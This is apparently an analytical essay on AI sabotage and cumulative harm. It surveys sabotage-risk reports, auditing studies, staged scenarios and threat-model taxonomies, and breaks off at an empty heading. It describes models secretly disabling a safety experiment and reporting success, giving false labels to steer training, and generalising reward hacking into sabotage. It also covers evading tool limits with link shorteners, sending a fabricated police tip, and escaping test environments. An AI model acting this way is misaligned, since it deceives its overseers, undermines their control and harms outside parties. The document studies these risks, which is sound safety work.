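A log with mislabelled faults looks the same whether the agent made honest mistakes, took shortcuts or sabotaged it. Counting the mistakes doesn't help much. If an honest agent mislabels one fault in 20 at random, about 2% of logs with 12 faults will lose three or more of them. A company with 1,000 such logs should expect error alone to keep about 20 alarms from going off, and one deliberate case would be hard to pick out among them. Shortcuts are even harder to tell from sabotage, because they also consistently skew the entries in one direction.

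Sabotage can be hard to detect even with a full record of the work. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, had a human expert carry out research projects, some honestly and some with deliberate flaws. Human auditors spent up to 90 minutes on each record, with help from AI tools. Given one honest and one sabotaged project, they would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious about 59% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. The best AI auditors would do so about 74% of the time. If only 1% of real projects contained sabotage, fewer than 2% of the human auditors' alarms would be correct. The expert knew the honest result before starting, an advantage that a real saboteur might lack.

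### The case of AI developers

Researchers worry most about sabotage inside the companies that build AI, because models now write much of the code and do part of the research used to build their successors. Claude writes the large majority of the production code that Anthropic adopts, according to a news report carried by Webull. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes heavy internal use of an unreleased model, "Model 2", to write software and automate engineering. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in November the evaluator METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

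In the factory, the false entries can damage pumps. At an AI developer, corrupted work could affect the next model, for example by spoiling its training data or weakening the tests meant to find its faults. That model would then help build the one after it. None of this work involves a decision about a consumer, though some laws on frontier models impose duties on internal deployment.

Anthropic (2025), a pilot report on sabotage risk, gave further reasons for concern about sabotage within an AI developer. The developer's staff tend to give a model powerful access before anyone else does. The company also has large computing resources that could be useful to a misaligned model, and questions about the model's future come up there more often than elsewhere.

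### Anthropic's 2025 report

The pilot report covered Anthropic's models as of summer 2025, mainly Claude Opus 4. It defined sabotage risk as the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". The definition left out harm in which people's bad intentions play a central part, as well as lesser faults such as flattering users or writing code that works only on the tests it will face. A falsified pump log is sabotage in the ordinary sense, but Anthropic would have counted it only if it contributed significantly to a later catastrophe.

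Anthropic's argument rested on three claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable on very complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when someone told it to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

If the first two claims are true, a plan with many difficult steps will probably fail and be noticed. If the third is true, a plan that needs thousands of small harmful acts is also unlikely, because nothing would keep the model working towards the same end. Anthropic acknowledged that the claims give less protection against a single simple act, so it also examined nine routes to catastrophe one by one. These included tampering with a few important safety experiments, planting weaknesses in code for later models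 to exploit, and corrupting those models' training data.

For some routes to harm, Anthropic relied on how it used the model as well as on the model's limits. Because staff still took part in every critical stage of research, the company thought a model that deliberately did safety work badly would be unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. It expected staff involvement to offer less protection as it automated more of the work.

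Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". They gave no probability because staff could not agree on a precise one. They published the report with an internal review and another by METR.

Much of this argument depended on Opus 4 being a weak agent, but newer models can work alone for far longer than tens of minutes. The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. Most of the reassurance now depends on Anthropic's ability to notice misbehaviour, and the report lists as a limitation that models may be better at hiding it than the company believes.

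### Staged scenarios from summer 2026

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026) placed models from six companies in simulated workplaces and looked for serious misbehaviour. The events were fictional, even when a scenario was set at a real company.

In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a safety project at Google DeepMind. The team planned to change a model, and Gemini objected that the change would stop the model from saying that it withdrew consent. The project lead overruled the objection. Gemini then altered the experiment so that it had no effect and reported that the experiment had finished successfully. It admitted this only when the lead asked direct questions before release. Without those questions, the team would have released the model without the intended change.

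Gemini interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Nine models, including Kimi, overrode the team in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs but told it what they had done. That is still a serious failure to follow instructions, but a team that knows about the change can reverse it instead of building on a false result.

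In another scenario, a founder who was closing his company asked an agent to tidy a file of its assets. GPT-5.5 removed the line that showed a $35,000 transfer to his personal account, but later refused to rewrite the board minutes to suggest that the board had approved the payment. Models tampered with records in anywhere from none of 20 runs (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) to all 20 (DeepSeek V4). The models that tampered were obeying a dishonest user, so this was not sabotage, but an investor who relied on the altered file would still be misled.

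### Labels that depend on their use

The third case in Lynch and colleagues' work comes closest to separating sabotage from error. Developers increasingly use one model to judge another's behaviour, and the judge's labels can determine what goes into training. In this case, the judges read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help maintain a system for surveillance of citizens. They had to label whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no.

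The researchers kept the transcripts the same and changed what they told the judge about the labels. Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label in 85.6% of its answers when told that a truthful label would help train future models not to refuse in this way, and in 16.7% when told that the false label would have that effect instead. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. A judge that had misunderstood the transcripts would have made about as many mistakes either way. In their written reasoning, some judges also acknowledged the refusal and then explained why they would not label it truthfully.

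The same method would work on the maintenance log. The factory could give the agent the same 12 notes twice, once with a statement that an alert would shut down the pumps and once without. If the agent left out the faults only when the statement was included, misread abbreviations would be a poor explanation.

Clearer instructions, with a stricter definition of following an instruction, cut Mythos Preview's rate of false labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, largely because it declined to give any valid label in about three quarters of its answers. This is much better for a developer, who can see that a label is missing but not that it is false. However, Sonnet 4.6 gave the false label 26.7% of the time even when it had an explicit option to decline.

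Models from other companies gave far fewer false labels, between 1.1% and 14.4% in the original version. But the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. A different set of transcripts might have led GPT or Gemini models to give false labels as often as Claude models did.

### When shortcuts lead to sabotage

The 2025 sabotage report treated test-specific code as a separate problem. That November, Anthropic researchers reported results that cast some doubt on this separation. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned rewards. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. In tests, it sometimes sabotaged code for safety research.

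The programming tasks came from Anthropic's real training process, but the researchers had deliberately taught the model about cheating, and the sabotage occurred in a test. The experiment shows that cheating can lead to sabotage, but not how often it does so in ordinary training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar progression, in which a model moves from exploiting one flawed test to a general habit of pursuing whatever its evaluators will reward. This progression isn't inevitable, since Anthropic had seen Opus 4 write code to fit particular tests and had found no sign that this had spread into broader deception.

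If the link holds up, a developer that finds a model cheating on its tests has more to fix than the tests.

### Risk ratings

Anthropic has continued to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models. Its ratings for early 2026 are in the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview.

| Date | Model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
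| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

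Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". When it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic explained that it had become less certain after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, in which they broke into outside organisations. It had not caught a model sabotaging its research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low", and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the same rating for Mythos 5.2.

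The August rating received limited outside scrutiny. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers working this way can find gaps in an argument, but they can't check whether the monitoring behind it works as described. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

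There is less evidence from real use than from simulations, and the behaviour it shows is milder. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Opus 4.6 sent emails and took risky actions in coding tasks without permission. Some of this overeager behaviour occurred during pilot use inside Anthropic. It resembles the PocketOS deletion more than the secret tampering in Lynch and colleagues' scenarios. Shenoy and colleagues write that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of secretly underperforming.

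### Do staged tests overstate the risk?

Sceptics can point out that Lynch and colleagues set out to find failures and adjusted their scenarios until some appeared. The Gemini scenario gave the model a moral objection, broad access and a manager who had stopped listening, which is close to the plot of a film about a rogue AI. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test, so it may partly have been playing the role the scenario suggested. The 11 secret interventions are therefore very weak evidence of how often a model would do this in a real laboratory, and Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates.

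Other staged tests have found no sabotage. In their *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5 and three Claude models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. An automated grader flagged some runs, but people checked a sample of these and found only false alarms. Two of the Claude models often refused to take part in research they classed as inappropriate, but they did so openly.

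But a model's suspicion that it is being tested also makes good results less reassuring, because the model may behave better than it would at work. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, it is hard to know how far to discount a good result.

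Souly and colleagues distinguish between two reasons a model might suspect that it is being tested: the task is unusual, or something about the simulated files or users looks fake. In the first case, the model would probably be just as suspicious if a real laboratory gave it the same task, so the test could still predict its behaviour. Models could barely tell the simulations of everyday coding from real use, but the sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests. Souly and colleagues accept that they could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

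## Small actions that add up

Three false entries in the factory's maintenance log were enough to stop an inspection, though two would have changed nothing. The result was a cumulative harm, which many actions produce together even though each does little or nothing on its own. AI agents can cause a lot of cumulative harm because a company can run huge numbers of them cheaply and many are copies of a single model.

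### How harm grows with the number of actions

Suppose a police force has a website for tips about unsolved crimes, and AI agents start sending it worthless ones. If an officer needs two minutes to read each tip, 30,000 of them in a year would waste 1,000 hours of police time. This harm is proportional to the number of actions, like the $30 a month that each tenant overpaid in the earlier example, so blocking a tenth of the worthless tips would save a tenth of the wasted time.

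In other cases, harm appears only once the total passes a threshold. Say the officers can read 200 tips a day and the public sends 150. Fifty false tips a day from agents would only use up the officers' spare time. If the agents send 60, the backlog grows by ten tips a day, and after 100 days a real tip waits five days before anyone reads it. No single false tip caused that delay, and blocking one would barely shorten it.

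In a ratchet, each step makes the next harder to reverse. The police might install an AI filter to deal with a flood of bad tips and move their tip readers to other work, one at a time. The first reader could easily come back. By the time the last one leaves, nobody may remember what a useful tip about a twenty-year-old case looks like, and the force would have to train new readers from scratch. This could happen even while the number of bad tips was falling.

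A regulator can usefully reduce proportional harm at any point, but can easily stop a ratchet only near the start. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a working paper on AI regulation, Paz (2025) argues that the timing of a rule matters as much as its content. He thinks laws that sort AI systems into risk classes fail here, partly because companies adapt to them. A firm can split a high-risk system into parts that each look harmless without making the whole any safer.

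That is a weakness of any rule that examines one system or one action at a time. But Paz holds that no refinement of the risk-based approach could fix it, which seems too strong. Fixed rules can deal with cumulative harm if someone measures the total. For example, stock exchanges halt trading when the whole market falls, regardless of who caused the fall, and environmental regulators can assess a new project together with existing ones.

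### Kahn's railway

The economist Alfred Kahn described this kind of ratchet in his 1966 article *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, using the loss of passenger trains in Ithaca, New York, as his example. The railway was the only reliable way in and out of town in all weather. But on most days travellers preferred to drive, fly or take the bus, so ticket sales no longer covered the cost of running the trains, and the railway ended the service.

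Each traveller had chosen sensibly for the day's journey without choosing to close the railway. They might have paid something to keep it as insurance against snow, but the only choice they had was how to make each trip.

An organisation that approves AI agents one task at a time can take on a risk that nobody decided to accept. A hospital might let an agent write appointment letters, then sort referrals, then answer complaints, with good reasons each time. It could end up unable to run its own office during an outage.

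Identifying a tyranny of small decisions, as Kahn describes it, requires showing that people would have decided differently if they had faced the large decision. Otherwise, a result that looks bad may not be a mistake. If the people of Ithaca would not have paid enough to cover the railway's costs, even when asked to choose between keeping it and losing it, then closing it was reasonable. This limit also matters for the larger claims about AI later on.

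### The harmless torturers

Someone who contributes to a cumulative harm can offer the excuse that their own action made no difference to anyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a thousand torturers each have one victim and press a button a thousand times. No single press makes the pain noticeably worse, but together they cause agony. The torturers then switch to pressing once for every victim. The victims suffer just as much, but each torturer can now truthfully say that he has made nobody's pain noticeably worse.

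If an act with no noticeable effect on anyone cannot be wrong because of its effects, none of these torturers acts wrongly. Parfit thought this absurd and rejected the principle. He offered two explanations of why pressing the button is wrong. A pain can get slightly worse even if the victim can't detect the change, so each press may harm the victim. Even if it doesn't, the press can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

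Judging the torturers' acts as a set captures what most people find wrong with them, but a torturer can still object. If the other 999 will press their buttons whatever he does, the victims will be in agony anyway, and it is unclear what his refusal would achieve.

Shelly Kagan argued in a 2011 article, *Do I Make a Difference?*, that some press must make a noticeable difference after all. If a victim were asked about his pain after every press, he would report none at first and agony by the end, so at some point his answer would have to change. Any press could be the one that changes it, which gives every torturer a reason to stop. Julia Nefsky replied that a change in the victim's answer needn't reflect a difference he can feel. People asked to rate nearly identical pains will answer inconsistently, as they do when asked exactly when a man becomes bald.

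Even where a sharp threshold exists, the chance that one more action will cross it varies widely. If the police website receives five false tips a day and could handle 50, one more has practically no chance of causing a delay. Kagan's argument is much stronger when the total is already near the limit, but an individual contributor usually can't see the total.

Most of this dispute does not apply to an AI developer. The puzzle arises because a thousand people each control a tiny part of the harm, but a company that sets up one model to act a million times controls all of it. Its position is closer to that of the torturer who pressed one button a thousand times, who had little excuse. The puzzle still applies when the harm comes from many companies, or from many users who each run an agent or two.

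### A million actions by one model

Copies of a model also tend to make mistakes together, though this doesn't change the expected number of errors. If agents take N actions in a day and each action has a probability p of being an error, they will make Np errors on average. With a million actions and an error rate of one in 10,000, that is 100 errors a day.

How far the total strays from 100 depends on the pairwise correlation, r. It is 0 if an error in one action says nothing about errors in the others, and 1 if all the actions go right or wrong together. Each action has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of those variances plus a term for every pair of actions that might fail together:

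variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)rp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

A million actions form about a trillion ordered pairs, so even a very small correlation between actions accounts for most of the variance in their total effect. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.

| Correlation between actions | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
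| 0 | 100 | about 10 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | about 100 |
| 0.001 | 100 | about 316 |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 1,000 |

If errors are uncorrelated, nearly every day brings between 70 and 130 of them. A standard deviation of 1,000 around an average of 100 requires a lopsided distribution, with few errors on most days and very many on a few, because the number of errors can't fall below zero. For example, the correlation would be about 0.01 if the agents made no errors on 99 days out of 100 and got 1% of their actions wrong on the remaining day, producing 10,000 errors.

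A reviewer who approves actions one at a time, without knowing which kind of day it is, faces the same one-in-10,000 risk on each action whether the errors are independent or correlated. She can reasonably approve each action and still let through 10,000 errors in a single day.

Random checks don't obviously help. If she inspects 100 actions each day, she will find an average of one error every 100 days, whether errors are independent or come in bursts. The error she finds will be one of roughly 100 that day if errors are independent, or one of 10,000 if they come in bursts. To tell which, she has to check more actions from the same day. Another 1,000 checks would probably find no errors if they are independent, but about ten more if it is a bad day.

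Running more agents doesn't reduce this variation if their errors are correlated. With independent errors, the standard deviation falls from a tenth of the average at a million actions a day to a hundredth at 100 million, but with a correlation of 0.01 it stays at about ten times the average however many actions there are.

The correlation matters most when harm has a threshold. An office that can correct 200 errors a day would almost never fall behind if the errors were independent, but with correlated errors it would need 50 days to clear the backlog from the bad day. If harm is strictly proportional to the number of errors, correlation doesn't change the expected total. Correlation also has an advantage, since a developer that finds a shared fault can correct it in every copy at once.

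Human staff make correlated mistakes because they follow the same manual and attend the same training. Mistakes by copies of a model are probably more correlated, because the copies share everything they have learned and often the same instructions. A shared environment adds to the correlation. Among the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, there were four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so an average over all the transcripts would have greatly understated the risk in that partner's tests.

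### A false tip about a murder

The police website in the example has a real counterpart. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The model made up the tip's claim that the sender had seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carrying them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it.

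After Anthropic's Claude submitted a false tip, police searched their records and found that it had been marked as spam and had never reached them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They still called the delay "unacceptable". The tip did no apparent damage, and Claude had made no decision about anyone, so a test based on decisions about individuals would not apply.

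Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases from tests and internal use. They fall into four categories:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

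Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases minimal and considered them much less severe than the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. That seems fair for the cases it describes, since a false tip in a spam folder does little harm.

Outsiders can't work out whether the total is small. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not say how many incidents it had found, how many transcripts it had reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred. (The four workarounds in the title are categories of incident.) Outsiders would need the missing figures to estimate an error rate. To estimate the correlation, they would also need to know how the incidents were spread across models, tasks and dates.

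Anthropic's explanation suggests that the errors were related. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Such a habit would come from training, so every copy of a model would have it, and a similar obstacle could trigger it in many places at once.

The reviewer's problem also shows in how the cases were found. Anthropic began its search in July with cybersecurity tests, looking first for severe incidents. It turned to minor ones only after finding no more severe cases in the wider set of runs that could have reached the internet. This order was sensible, but it means that small acts, which do harm through repetition, are reviewed last. By October the company was extending the search to a much larger set of lower-risk transcripts, to the company's internal use, and to training environments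 with internet access.

It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. It said the tools had blocked every case in the report. That is a useful minimum, but new kinds of behaviour are harder to catch.

Philadelphia's police had no agreement with Anthropic and no way to inspect or stop its agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call such settings "open environments", where agents work across public infrastructure that no central authority governs. A company can control every agent on its own systems, and partners can agree on common rules. But on the open internet, failures may appear only across a whole population of agents, which no single organisation can control.

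### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

Some researchers think that harms like these could eventually add up to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this possibility with the more familiar fear of a sudden AI takeover.

She calls the familiar version the decisive hypothesis. It runs roughly as follows:

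1. A highly intelligent AI system could have almost any final goal, including one with no place for human welfare.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being shut down, so the system would seek both.
3. The system would be capable enough to overcome human resistance.
4. The result would be an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation.

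The standard illustration is Nick Bostrom's machine that sets out to make as many paperclips as possible and turns people into raw material. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis needs no such machine:

1. AI causes many disruptions that are serious but survivable, such as manipulation, security failures, mass surveillance, economic upheaval and violations of rights.
2. These disruptions interact and make one another worse.
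3. They weaken institutions, markets and social trust faster than people repair them.
4. Once society is fragile enough, a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to another.
5. Society never recovers from the resulting collapse.

In this account, harm grows gradually until it crosses a threshold. The early damage may look like ordinary social problems, which Kasirzadeh argues researchers have separated too sharply from existential risk.

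Her third premise matters most. Suppose society's resilience starts at 100 and society becomes dangerously fragile at 40. If AI does three points of damage a year and people repair two, resilience falls to 40 in 60 years. If they repair three, it stays at 100. The argument therefore depends on the gap between damage and repair, and a long list of AI harms covers only the damage.

The fifth premise is also demanding. Wars, famines and financial crises have wrecked many societies, but people have generally rebuilt. Accumulated AI harms could be terrible for decades without being existential, and the first four premises don't establish that the collapse would be permanent.

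Another objection is that accumulated harms might not count as a catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, reserves the word for one decisive event and does not apply it to a series of events that are bad only when taken together. California's SB 53 similarly defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident. But Kasirzadeh's story includes a final triggering event. Ord could accept that event as decisive and still agree that the causes lay in the preceding decades, and those causes matter more to someone deciding what to prevent than whether the outcome is called a catastrophe.

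Recovery times would be good evidence for or against the hypothesis. It would gain support if hospitals, banks and public services took longer to recover from each successive disruption, or if failures in one sector increasingly brought down others. It would lose support if disruptions became more frequent but recovery stayed quick and organisations fixed the weaknesses they exposed. A count of AI incidents can't settle the question, since it may rise only because more people use AI.

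### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of human control that might not involve a collapse at all. Economic output could be rising and public offices working efficiently while people lost their influence over both. The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. The economy, culture and the state serve human interests partly because they depend on people to work, buy, create, pay taxes and cooperate.
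2. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at most of these things.
3. Firms and governments that keep people in those roles lose out to competitors that don't.
4. As institutions need people less, they have weaker reasons to serve them, and votes and consumer choices have less effect.
5. Losses of influence in one area weaken people's ability to resist in the others, for example when those who own AI systems can shape both the news and the law.
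6. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process.

This outcome can come about without anyone wanting it and without any AI system being hostile. Each replacement may be as sensible as a traveller's choice to drive instead of taking the train. But each one also makes the process harder to reverse, because it removes some of the power that people would need to undo it.

The first premise has some support from history. Governments that get their revenue from oil instead of taxes often have less need to bargain with their citizens. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since most no longer work but still have considerable political influence in many democracies. However, they live in states that still depend on a large number of workers, many of whom have parents and expect to grow old. Neither case is close to an economy that hardly needs human labour.

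The second premise looks more plausible now than when the paper appeared in January 2025. Claude already writes most of the production code at Anthropic. But code is easier to check than much other work, and Reid and colleagues note that agents struggle most where nobody can quickly verify the result, as in law and long-range planning.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a narrower version of the process, in which AI displaces workers who then can't afford basic necessities. Much of the remedy it proposes is downstream, in managing AI's spread through society and meeting people's economic needs. A guaranteed income might solve that problem but leave Kulveit and colleagues' problem largely untouched, because people who depend on payments from the state have less leverage over it than people whose work the state depends on.

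### Would people resist?

The most developed criticism comes from the philosopher Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. People who see their jobs or rights disappearing can organise, strike, sue, vote for different leaders or refuse to use the technology. Jedlička thinks a forecast in which society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition is implausible on its face.

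The criticism is strongest against Kasirzadeh's third premise, because resistance and reform are forms of repair. It is weaker against gradual disempowerment. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If an AI system can do their jobs the next morning, workers may be just as angry but have much less power. Kulveit and colleagues also don't say that the outcome is inevitable. They call for international coordination, regulation and ways to strengthen human influence, which would make little sense if nobody could resist.

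So the real disagreement is probably about timing. Jedlička expects conflict before or during the spread of AI, when people still have leverage. Kulveit and colleagues worry that each step will seem too small to fight over until people have lost that leverage. Jedlička instead suggests that merely expecting very advanced AI could cause a sudden social rupture, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank.

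Some readers in the alignment field also objected that people with trustworthy AI assistants could simply ask them how to avoid losing power. Kulveit responded in a 2025 essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, that objections like this tend to move the hard part of the problem elsewhere. An assistant might give a citizen excellent advice on protecting her interests, but she would still need some way to make a government or company listen.

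A fall in wages as a share of national income would be weak evidence for gradual disempowerment, because people could lose income and keep their political power. The evidence would be stronger if governments that came to rely on taxing AI companies also became less responsive to their voters, or if competition forced institutions to give up trying to restore human control over some task. Successful reversals would count against the argument. If voters made a public agency stop using an AI system and the agency did not fall behind, at least one step towards disempowerment would have proved reversible. Jedlička's view would be weakened if large and well-organised movements opposed AI for years without affecting its use.

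A lack of such evidence tells us little early on, when a slow process would look the same as no process. It is also unclear who would be responsible for looking. Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each risk they examine, but they cover failures that arise when agents interact. This leaves out gradual disempowerment, in which every agent may do exactly what its owner wanted and there is no single failure to attribute to anyone.

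## Which alignment threat models the test misses

Researchers who study dangerous AI usually work with threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI system could come to cause a given harm. Examples include gradual disempowerment and an agent that sabotages safety research. Few well-known threat models describe a system that an individual-decision test would cover, largely because researchers sort threats by features unrelated to decisions about particular people.

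### How researchers sort the threats

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the usual division of AI risks into misuse, in which people use a system unethically, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They proposed a third category, structure, for the incentives and pressures that lead to that step. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. A risk is structural to the extent that changing the behaviour of one person or system would not reduce it much.

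Some researchers dislike the word "accident" because it can make negligence like Uber's sound blameless. In the discussion below *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort large-scale harms by who is accountable for the technology. If no unified group created the technology, they classify the harm as diffusion of responsibility. If a group did, they ask whether it expected a major impact, foresaw harm, intended harm or was acting for a state. The answers give five more types. At one end is a product that spreads further than anyone expected, and at the other is a weapon of war.

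*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is when agents share a goal but fail to work together, and conflict is when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is when agents cooperate where people don't want them to, as in a market. Aligning every agent with its owner would not be enough to prevent these failures, since the owners may have conflicting interests.

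The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts risks by source into malicious use by people, malfunctions of the AI system, and systemic risks from widespread adoption, such as effects on jobs. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.) The 2025 edition also covered bias, but the 2026 edition leaves it out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Laws like Colorado's mainly address bias in decisions about people, so the report now has very little subject matter in common with them.

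### Eight threat models and four conditions

Colorado's four conditions are personal data, an output that helps decide something about a person, a covered domain, and material influence. The table lists the first condition that a typical case of each threat model fails.

| Threat model | Typical case | Result under the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A coding agent rewrites a failing test instead of fixing the program. | Fails: no personal data |
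| Loss of control | An agent that runs a company's servers and email disables its monitoring and ignores orders to stop. | Fails: no decision about a person |
| Unauthorised self-copying | A model copies its own files to a server outside the company. | Fails: no personal data |
| Sabotage | A research agent alters a safety experiment so that it has no effect. | Fails: no personal data |
| Collusion among agents | Competing sellers' agents keep the price of bottled drinks high. | Fails: no personal data |
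| Manipulation of a key official | An assistant that reads a minister's emails talks her out of closing an unsafe power station. | Fails: no decision about a person |
| Hidden bias in hiring or lending | A bank's model gives women lower credit scores than equally reliable men. | The test applies |
| Gradual disempowerment | Thousands of organisations hand work to AI systems, one task at a time. | Fails as a whole: the process is not a technology that handles personal data, though some steps would pass |

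These results vary by case because a threat model describes what has gone wrong with a system, whereas the test depends on what job the system was doing. For example, if a bank rewards its loan model for keeping defaults low and the model learns to reject nearly everyone, that is reward hacking. The test applies because the model was scoring applicants.

The test misses most of these threats mainly because it requires a decision about a person, so adding personal data to the other cases would change little. For example, a model might steal someone's identity to rent the server it copies itself to. It would then be processing personal data, but nobody would be using its output to decide anything about that person.

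Loss of control shows how far the test is from what worries researchers. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such a system would need the capabilities to escape control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. They identify three features of the setting that matter:

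- how critical the systems it deals with are
- what resources and channels it can reach
- what actions it has permission to take.

The test covers a model that can only rank job applicants, which scores low on all three, but not an agent that can create new servers on a cloud platform, which scores high.

Experts disagree widely about how likely these scenarios are. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities these scenarios require. In one laboratory study they describe, a model copied what it took to be its own files to a new server, but models still failed at steps such as passing identity checks to rent computing power. They made this judgment before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left their test environment and took control of at least one machine at Hugging Face.

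Laws other than Colorado's may also miss the harm from collusion between AI agents. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) distinguishes deviant behaviour by AI agents, which departs from technical or social norms, from unlawful behaviour, which breaks a rule, and from crime. Its example of behaviour that is only deviant is two agents that distort prices in an online marketplace without doing anything explicitly illegal. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a similar risk in electricity markets, where trading agents on a smart grid might tacitly collude or all follow the same signal. Competition law often permits such behaviour, so it would be odd to single out Colorado's law for missing it.

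### A misaligned model that screens job applicants

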